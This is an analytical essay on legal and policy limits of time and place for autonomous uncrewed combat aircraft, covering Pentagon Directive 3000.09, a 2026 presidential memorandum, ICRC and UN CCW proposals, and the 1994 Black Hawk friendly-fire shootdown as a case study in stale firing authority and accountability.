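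The first two answers hold only if the aircraft has no autonomous mode that needs review. Scharre points out that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, unlike the one for crewed vehicles, does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be time-critical. An Air Force lawyer might therefore argue that a wingman could shoot at a fighter 40 miles away because it threatened another wingman. If officials accepted that argument, a supervised patrol could look much like an ordinary offensive one without going to the three senior reviewers.

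Before development, reviewers check that the weapon is designed to work within a timeframe and an area, and that the way it chooses targets accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they check its tests, training and legal review, and whether programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. This second review has no separate item on time and area, although the general policy still requires testers to address those limits.

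A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. An uncrewed wingman approved to shoot cruise missiles over the open sea would need one before it could attack crewed fighters over a front line. Changing the vendor of its mission software might also require one, even if the separate checker that enforces the zone stayed the same. But duration is not on the list, so extending the aircraft's authority to fire from 20 minutes to four hours might not require another review unless officials treated the change as a different mission.

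The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the general policy on time and area, so the Air Force would still have to build and test the wingman to stay within limits, but the three officials would not have checked that it did. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver provision has no such exception, although another paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

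### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) until 3 September, 90 days later, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. No update had been published by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest one available.

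The memorandum does not mention limits of time or place, and its general aims could support either looser or tighter control. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a shorter senior review or wider exemptions. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what they do and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct an uncrewed wingman while its link is jammed. Applied strictly, the requirement would end the aircraft's authority to fire as soon as the link failed. A looser reading might accept a time limit and a shot limit as corrective action taken in advance.

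The memorandum also forbids any company to keep the ability to disable a military AI system, or to modify it materially without the government's approval. A manufacturer could still build zone and time limits into an uncrewed wingman, but the government would have to control them.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the department had assessed the risk that adversaries would provoke it. An enemy might, for example, manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's forces, and the ally might then close its bases or airspace to American aircraft. A wingman patrolling a zone over an allied country would carry that risk, since a spoofed position or a false track could cause it to hit allied forces.

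According to the letter, the 2023 directive ensures that autonomous weapons are "geographically delimited in use". The directive requires only that a weapon be able to respect a commander's limits, and it leaves the limits to the commander. Gallego's wording is somewhat stronger and would make a better rule.

Congress has added reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of waivers under the directive. These provisions would let the committees learn of an uncrewed wingman allowed to fire within a zone, including one fielded without senior review in an emergency, but they do not limit the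 size of the zone or how long the aircraft may fire there.

The Pentagon also approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a larger part in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and relayed in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) gives more detail, but it is a Chinese-language account of Western press reports by a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless. According to Sputnik, humans initiate action under the current rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. The article adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries might require fully autonomous systems.

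If the account is accurate, the doctrine anticipates the kind of delegation that the Air Force now excludes for its uncrewed wingmen. The doctrine would not authorise that delegation, because doctrine describes how forces should plan and fight, and the aircraft would still be subject to the directive's approval process.

### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians. It also recommended requiring human supervision with the ability to intervene in time. A zone, an expiry time and a shot limit would meet the recommendation on duration, area and scale, but an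 uncrewed wingman whose communications were jammed would still fall short on supervision.

The ICRC wants to allow only "military objectives by nature" as targets, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. Software that then acted on the earlier information would destroy a civilian bus.

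This restriction would reduce the danger of stale authority, because a tank does not become a civilian vehicle in the hour after a commander opens a kill box. A commander could reasonably authorize attacks on tanks for longer than attacks on trucks. But the restriction would not reduce the risk of friendly fire. An F/A-18 is military by nature whichever side is flying it, so in air combat the time limit would still depend mainly on how soon a friendly aircraft could arrive.

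The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target description represents people. The ban would probably not stop an uncrewed wingman from attacking a crewed fighter that its software identifies by radar return, because that target description represents an aircraft, even though there is a person inside.

### The UN expert group's draft

States discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose mine protocol contains the 30-day limit on scattered anti-personnel mines. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group agreed in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of target and how long and how widely the weapons operate. That year states asked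 the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands, as chair, then developed the elements in successive drafts known as the rolling text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator set the target parameters. A wingman acting on delegated authority in a zone would therefore fall under the draft.

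The draft recommends limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously. These limits closely match the target, time, place and shot conditions of the firing rule set out earlier. The draft also recommends that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it have a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. The "or" means a state could rely on a recall signal alone, which an enemy can jam.

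Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. That would rightly prevent a wingman from extending its own time limit or zone. A strict reading might also prevent useful changes, such as shrinking the zone as the navigation system drifts. A better version would forbid only changes that widen the aircraft's authority to fire, or would count a formula for shrinking the zone, approved beforehand by a commander, as one of the parameters.

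The draft also recommends confining a weapon's operation to a "defined perimeter", but does not specify whether the perimeter applies to the weapon, its target or both. If the perimeter applied only to the aircraft, its missiles could still strike targets outside it.

Under the draft, states "should" take all of these measures. Its firmer rule prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Limits of time and place are one way to comply with that prohibition, but the draft makes no particular limit compulsory.

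### Disagreement in Geneva

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70 a year later. The ICRC welcomed the next version, a draft report of July 2026, but objected that it no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

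The expert group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the last day, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported doubts among diplomats that the countries would agree. The countries adopted a report that day, but interpretations of it differed at once. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as leaving out some of the progress made but enough to start negotiations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) had the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?"

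Turkey's statement shows how much states could disagree while accepting the same words. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey understood the references to human judgement and control as adding nothing to existing law. It also said they did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. On that view, an uncrewed wingman with delegated authority could lawfully fire inside a zone if it met the ordinary rules on attacks. Supporters of a treaty think those rules leave gaps, partly because the rules bind states and people, but no person makes a fresh decision when software selects the target.

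The United States and Russia also hold that existing law is enough. A Defense Department directive already requires a timeframe and a geographic area for the department's weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it, as the June memorandum shows. A treaty, by contrast, would bind later administrations and expose American operations to other countries' interpretations.

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November for a review conference, held every few years to decide on new rules. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters of a treaty, and a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. Its wording changed from a "protocol"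 to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then to just an instrument. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions".

Both were gone by about 3:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal force undecided. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Because the convention works by consensus, any party can also block the next step.

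States that want firm limits could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need American or Russian consent, and they could set the limits in minutes or square kilometres. But the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States, which plans to own at least 500 uncrewed wingmen by 2032, joined neither of the earlier two.

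## Whether a zone drawn earlier still carries the commander's judgment

Suppose a commander draws a fighter engagement zone at 06:00, opens it from 10:00 to 12:00, and lets an uncrewed wingman fire at enemy fighters there without asking anyone. At 11:40, with its link jammed, the wingman shoots down a fighter that nobody on the commander's staff knew about. The shot may respect every limit of place and time in a directive or treaty, but official standards leave open whether a person decided on it. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. Tan notes that in 2016 the American mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

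A defender of delegation would say that the commander decided on the 11:40 shot at 06:00. The argument has four premises:

1. The commander judged that the wingman may attack any target of a given description in this zone during these hours.
2. That judgment rested on certain facts, for example that no friendly aircraft would be there.
3. Those facts still hold when the wingman fires.
4. If they stop holding, the software detects the change and holds fire.

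If all four are true, the shot carries the commander's judgment even if the commander is asleep at 11:40. The facts might hold at that time only by luck, so the commander needs a reason to expect them to hold whenever the wingman fires. Software that reliably detects changes would be one reason. A short time limit would be another, because it leaves less time for anything to change.

### A judgment about a class of targets

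Critics argue that judging a class of targets is not the same as judging each target in it. Article 36, a British campaign group, wants international law to require meaningful human control over each individual attack, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Some governments hold that commanders exercise this control when they plan an operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) associate that position with the Netherlands and reject it as too permissive.

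A class description such as "any enemy fighter" does not distinguish a pilot who is trying to defect, or who has strayed into the zone in a damaged aircraft, from any other enemy pilot. The rules of engagement for a no-fly zone over Iraq in the 1990s required pilots to consider both possibilities, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who discussed targeting with more than fifty military practitioners, replies that the critics look for control in the wrong place. Her example, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), is an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound through thick cloud at night. Before take-off, planners give the pilot a package that describes the compound, lists its coordinates, estimates the harm to civilians, recommends bombs and marks the aim points. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to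 within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer indicates. The pilot never sees the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

This routine mission would involve very little human control if control meant the last person's judgment about the target. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, concludes that control is spread across everyone who set the objectives, approved the target and estimated the harm, and estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Much of that work happens long before a weapon is released, so a gap between the judgment and the shot is not new.

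Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, places human control in one decision near the end of that process, after which nobody can influence the violence. That decision is pulling the trigger for a sniper, the last chance to redirect for a cruise missile that controllers can steer in flight, and the launch for an aircraft programmed to find and attack tanks in an area. The person deciding must consider how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect, and should postpone or cancel the attack if not convinced that the results will be lawful. Roorda argues that the law of war does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians, as long as people use it only where its effects will comply with the law.

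This account fits an uncrewed wingman awkwardly, because its point of no return depends on its link to the operator. The operator can recall the wingman until the enemy jams the link, so the enemy would choose when human control ends. A commander therefore has to decide before take-off as though the link will fail as soon as the wingman reaches the zone.

The F-16 example also supports zones less than it appears to. The pilot did not judge the compound, but other people had examined it and approved an attack on it, whereas nobody had examined the fighter that appeared at 11:40. Roorda separates targets that staff have identified individually, such as a certain vehicle at a certain place, from targets that only belong to an approved set, such as vehicles of a certain type. Under NATO's process, staff must gather more information about a target of the second kind before anyone attacks it, a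 step that a firing rule would give to software.

A commander can judge a whole class of targets in advance when no difference between its members would change the decision. Cruise missiles nearly meet this condition because they have no pilot who might defect and hardly ever have an innocent reason to approach an airbase. Crewed fighters differ in ways that matter, and trucks differ far more. A doctor who leaves a standing order letting nurses give a drug to any patient with certain symptoms still relies on the nurse to stop if something about a patient looks wrong, much as a commander who opens a kill box relies on the crew.

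### Facts the commander took for granted

A commander who draws a zone relies on more facts than anyone could list. Staff will have checked the airspace control order for friendly flights. The commander also assumes, probably without thinking, that the war will still be going on at noon and that the raid the zone protects will go ahead. The aircraft's software can monitor only the facts that somebody wrote into its firing rule.

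In an example from Tan, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks, even within the area they were sent to search, and that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

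Whether scattering breaks the chain depends on why the commander wanted the formation attacked and where the tanks went. If the aim was to destroy as many tanks as possible and the ground is empty desert, scattering makes the tanks harder to find but gives the commander no reason to change the order. If the aim was to stop a massed assault on a bridge, the assault has already broken up, and the commander might prefer to save the drones. If the tanks have hidden in a village, the staff's estimate of civilian harm, made for open ground, no longer applies. A firing rule that tested only for "enemy tank" would allow the attack in all three cases.

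The drones may also find the wrong tanks. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the drones need another ten minutes to arrive, the tanks could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of where the aircraft saw them, an area of about 700 square kilometres. Another unit's tanks, possibly friendly, could easily be inside that area.

A commander can reduce the problem by writing the reason for the attack into the order as conditions. For example, the order might allow the drones to attack only if they find at least six tanks within a kilometre of one another and no building within 300 metres. These conditions would prevent the attacks on the dispersed formation and in the village. They would not prevent an attack on tank crews who had climbed out to surrender, unless the order also covered that case.

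### Two Black Hawks in the no-fly zone

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from the airspace north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. Eflein explains in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* that pilots could destroy any Iraqi military aircraft they identified there, whatever it was doing, unless it had medical markings. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s used this authority to shoot down two helicopters that turned out to be US Army Black Hawks, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) is the fullest official review of the investigations.

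The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly aircraft were in the zone. The airspace control order required fighters to search it before any other aircraft entered. Commanders had made an exception for the Army's helicopters, which often flew to a base just inside the zone, but according to Leveson and colleagues, nobody had told the fighter pilots. The daily tasking order mentioned the helicopters, but with "as required" in place of flight times. Eflein found that the sheet pilots kept on their knees omitted even this line.

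The general in command flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had gone out of his way to obtain the helicopters' schedules, and he assumed that all the pilots had them, including those in the F-15 squadron. The operations plan, dated July 1991, made the commander of the ground forces responsible for coordinating helicopter flights, but that commander and most of the ground forces left that September. Nobody took over the task or revised the plan before the shootdown.

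An expiry time would not have corrected the pilots' picture of the zone. The coalition renewed the fighters' mission in a new tasking order every day, with the same information missing each time. The case is a more basic challenge than ageing to the premise that the facts still hold, because the pilots' belief that the zone contained no friendly helicopters was already false when they took off.

At 07:22 the lead pilot reported a low, slow contact to a controller aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft. The controller replied that nothing was showing at that position. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' identification signals, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. Other crew members knew that the helicopters had flown deeper into the zone, but nobody warned the F-15s.

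The lead pilot queried the helicopters electronically and received a friendly reply for about a second, which he later attributed to an "anomaly" in the system. Each pilot then made one fast pass and looked at the helicopters for two to four seconds. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He fired at 07:30. He told GAO that he had assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He had treated their presence in the zone as evidence of whose they were, although friendly helicopters had been flying there for three years.

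To catch such mistakes, the coalition's airspace control order required pilots to report any approach to an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS, who had authority to stop an engagement. Officials told GAO that they had designed the order to slow such encounters down. The pilots did not report their approach. The officer overheard them but expected them to check further before they fired. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored repeated orders from the officer on duty to break off an interception, so a working radio did not guarantee that pilots would obey a recall.

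Software might have done better than the pilots. It would not have skipped a compulsory report, and it could have held fire on any friendly reply, however brief. But it would have had the same false picture of the zone, since nobody had entered the helicopters' flight times. It could also have made the pilots' mistake of treating missing replies as a sign of an enemy. The president of the accident board blamed the missing replies on a wrong code in the helicopters' transponders, but a later Air Force analysis, which GAO accepted, found that the F-15s should have received a response to some of their queries whatever the code. Nobody has established why they did not.

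Whether software will detect a change therefore depends on where the information is. In 1994 it was aboard the AWACS, and a wingman whose link was jammed could not have received it. The pilots, however, had time to ask. The helicopters posed no threat, and the mission director said the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters left the zone. A commander who delegates authority to an uncrewed wingman could suspend that authority whenever the link works and the target is not threatening anyone.

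### Two tests of the commander's judgment

People who argue about whether a shot was the commander's decision may be asking whether the commander authorised this kind of shot, or whether the commander would authorise it on the present facts. The two tests give the same answer in quiet conditions and different answers when something has changed.

| Shot | Did the commander authorise this kind of shot? | Would the commander authorise it on the present facts? |
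|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter in the zone at 11:40, nothing else changed | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy fighter in the zone after a ceasefire that the wingman has not heard about | Yes | No |
| Tank from the scattered formation, now in a village | Yes, if the order said "enemy tanks" | Probably not without a new estimate of civilian harm |
| The two Black Hawks | Only if they had been the Iraqi helicopters the pilots took them for | No |

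Judging a shot by what the commander authorised has practical advantages. Software can compare the target, place and time with the written order, and a court can do the same afterwards from the same records. The test also prevents a commander from disowning a shot simply because it turned out badly. But a shot made on stale authority can always pass, because stale authority is by definition still formally valid.

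The Air Force defended the F-15 pilots with this kind of reasoning. According to Eflein, it said they had followed the rules of engagement. She doubts this, because the rules required a positive identification and the accident board found the visual passes inadequate. She also argues that if the pilots did follow the rules, the rules were at fault, because they let pilots attack an aircraft based on its nationality alone.

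Asking what the commander would authorise now is closer to what people usually mean by judgment, but this test needs a limit on which facts count. With perfect hindsight, every mistaken shot fails it, including those of careful crews who could not have known better. Under NATO doctrine, as Roorda quotes it, targeting decisions are judged by what was reasonably feasible at the time, but negligence and "willful blindness" are not excused. A fair test would count the facts that somebody in the force knew, or could have found out, in time to stop the shot. The Black Hawk shots fail even this limited test because the AWACS crew knew about the helicopters.

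Nobody can apply the present-facts test aboard a jammed aircraft, because the commander cannot be reached. The commander can, however, set limits in advance so that the answer is unlikely to change before the authority to fire ends, which makes the age of the zone important.

### The same zone, five minutes and twelve hours old

A wingman might fire at an enemy fighter in a zone the commander drew five minutes earlier, or in the same zone drawn twelve hours earlier, with no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby in either case. If the other facts are the same, the commander would approve both shots, so the zone's age alone does not stop a shot from reflecting the commander's judgment.

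The commander has much less reason to be confident in the older zone, though. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in every five minutes that some fact behind the zone changes, for instance because a friendly aircraft diverts into it. The chance that nothing has changed is 98 per cent after five minutes, about 78 per cent after an hour and about 5 per cent after twelve hours, so the shot in the older zone was right only by luck.

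A defender of delegation can answer that the commander's judgment may include a forecast. Someone who says at 06:00 that the zone will be clear until noon has made a judgment about noon, and Roorda expects decision-makers to make such judgments. The forecast is reasonable if the facts change slowly. In a zone over empty ocean, far from any air route, the chance of a change might be 0.01 per cent every five minutes, which would leave a nearly 99 per cent chance that nothing had changed after twelve hours. The limit on a zone's age must therefore depend on how quickly its facts can change, and the time-limit formula rests on the same principle.

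When a commander checks a zone against a current picture of the airspace and leaves it unchanged, the judgment behind the zone dates from that check. If the commander drew the zone twelve hours before a shot and checked it one hour before, the judgment is one hour old when the aircraft fires.

### A commander who cannot call the aircraft back

The commander's judgment can change while the zone and the target stay the same. Suppose the zone is open until noon and the uncrewed wingman's link to the commander fails at 10:40. At 11:00 the commander decides that the wingman should stop firing but cannot tell it. At 11:10 the wingman shoots down an enemy fighter.

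In one version, the commander has learned that a friendly tanker with a fuel leak is cutting through the zone. The wingman has missed this change, so its shot fails the present-facts test for the same reason as the shots at the Black Hawks. It fails even if the missile hits the enemy fighter and the tanker gets through unharmed, because the commander would not have accepted the risk.

In another version, nothing in the zone has changed, but the commander has reconsidered and concluded that protecting the raid was never worth the risk to friendly aircraft. The description, place and time all match an order that was valid when the wingman received it, but at 11:10 nobody believes that the wingman should shoot.

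A crewed fighter without a radio would also follow the old order, but its pilot would believe in the shot, or at least have considered it. With an uncrewed wingman, the commander is the only person who made the decision. If the commander has since abandoned it, the wingman would still fire under the commander's authority, but the shot would no longer reflect the commander's judgment.

Commanders may still have to answer for orders they withdrew too late. Private law has a comparable rule. When someone appoints an agent to buy and sell for them and then changes their mind, the agent's authority generally lasts until the agent learns of the change, and that person is bound by purchases made in the meantime. The rule settles who bears the consequences of a purchase, whether or not the person still wanted it.

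The commander can also still act at 11:00. Controllers can turn the tanker and other traffic away from the zone and warn nearby batteries and fighters that the wingman may still fire. A crewed fighter could fly close enough to pass the recall over a short-range link. If the danger were great enough, the commander could order the wingman destroyed. An expiry at 11:00 would have made these steps unnecessary.

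### The duty to cancel and the limits of declaring a zone

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, among other duties. It also requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This second duty is not assigned to any particular person, so it covers anyone able to stop the attack, including the crew.

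Designers must build an uncrewed wingman's software to hold fire if its own sensors show that a target is an airliner. If the commander finds out while the link works, the commander must send a recall. The hard case is when the commander knows but cannot reach the wingman. The protocol does not require every weapon to be recallable, and armies lawfully fire shells that nobody can call back. But a shell is in the air for a minute or so, while a wingman might go on choosing targets for two hours. The longer nobody can cancel, the more likely a reason to cancel will arise, so a commander who will be unable to cancel has good reason to keep that period short.

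Article 57 protects civilians and specially protected people and objects, so it would not forbid a mistaken attack on a friendly fighter, which falls under rules of engagement and military discipline. The protocol's detailed rules also apply to air warfare only where it may affect civilians on land. For other operations at sea or in the air, article 57 sets the looser standard of "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, but according to the Red Cross study of customary law that Roorda cites, the duty to cancel binds all states.

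Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. If a kill box covers a town with a fuel depot, a radar and a barracks in different districts, a commander may not bomb the box as though it were one target. A firing rule avoids this if it uses the box only to limit where the aircraft may search and tests each target separately. Lowering the software's threshold for attack inside the box would bring the rule closer to what Article 51 bans.

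The *San Remo Manual*, which a group of lawyers and naval experts completed in 1994, is not a treaty and applies to war at sea, but navies and governments often refer to it. It states that a country at war cannot escape its duties under the law of war by establishing a zone, and that the same law applies inside the zone as outside. It also limits a zone's area and duration to what military necessity strictly requires, and calls for the country to announce where the zone is and how long it will last.

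These rules do not let an attacker fire on an aircraft simply because it is inside the zone. A neutral airliner that ignores a published warning and enters is still civilian. Its presence may be a reason to look at it more closely, but the attacker has to meet the same standard for identifying it as a military target. The rules do not forbid delegation by zone, though. A commander can still argue that a small zone with a short time limit and a well-tested target description is a precaution, which is roughly how Roorda would describe it. His list of ways to make such attacks lawful includes smaller areas, shorter periods and less cluttered surroundings.

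### Who answers for a shot made on stale authority

Command responsibility is a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits an uncrewed wingman badly because software cannot commit a crime. Tan considers it an open question whether this liability would reach the commander who approved the original target if the drones in the tank example broke the law of war.

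Direct responsibility for one's own decision fits better. Roorda assigns responsibility to the person who lets the process pass the point of no return. On that view, a commander who opened a two-hour zone when the facts could be trusted for only 20 minutes would be responsible for that choice, whatever the software did later. The commander would not be at fault if an unforeseeable event had overturned a careful forecast. Roorda thinks cases where nobody can be held responsible are not unique to autonomous weapons, and that criminal law should deal with them.

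The Black Hawk case shows how hard it can be to identify who is responsible even when people make every decision. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The Air Force investigated 14 officers. One, the senior director aboard the AWACS, was court-martialed for dereliction of duty and acquitted. Another received a formal reprimand as non-judicial punishment, nine received administrative letters and three faced no adverse action. The two pilots were among those who received letters, and the Air Force later barred both from flying for three years.

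The officer who examined the AWACS crew's conduct advised against charging any of them with negligent homicide because he judged that the F-15 pilots' misidentification was an independent and unforeseeable act that came between the crew's failures and the deaths. With an uncrewed wingman, no pilot would stand between the people who supplied the air picture and the shot. A defence lawyer might blame the software instead, but its mistakes would be hard to call unforeseeable because testers would have measured how often it misidentified aircraft. Delegation would probably move legal exposure towards the staff officers and controllers whom a pilot's decision now partly shields.

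Different failures would point to different people:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The zone was open for longer than its facts could be trusted | The commander who set the expiry |
| Someone renewed the authority without checking current information | The person who renewed it |
| Staff knew of a friendly flight and did not report it | The officer responsible for that information |
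| Testers knew that the software confused two types of aircraft and did not tell the commander | The testers and the officials who approved the weapon |
| Everyone acted carefully and an unforeseeable event intervened | Possibly no individual, though the state may still owe compensation |

This scheme works only if someone has a duty to watch each fact. NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, but they do not assign particular duties such as telling the F-15 pilots about the helicopters, which was nobody's job after September 1991. A commander who opens a zone for an uncrewed wingman could record the facts it depends on and assign an officer to each, with instructions to cancel the authority to fire, or refuse to renew it, if that fact is no longer true. If the link is down, the officer's warning will not reach the wingman, and responsibility for any shots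 it fires before the authority expires returns to the commander who chose the expiry time.
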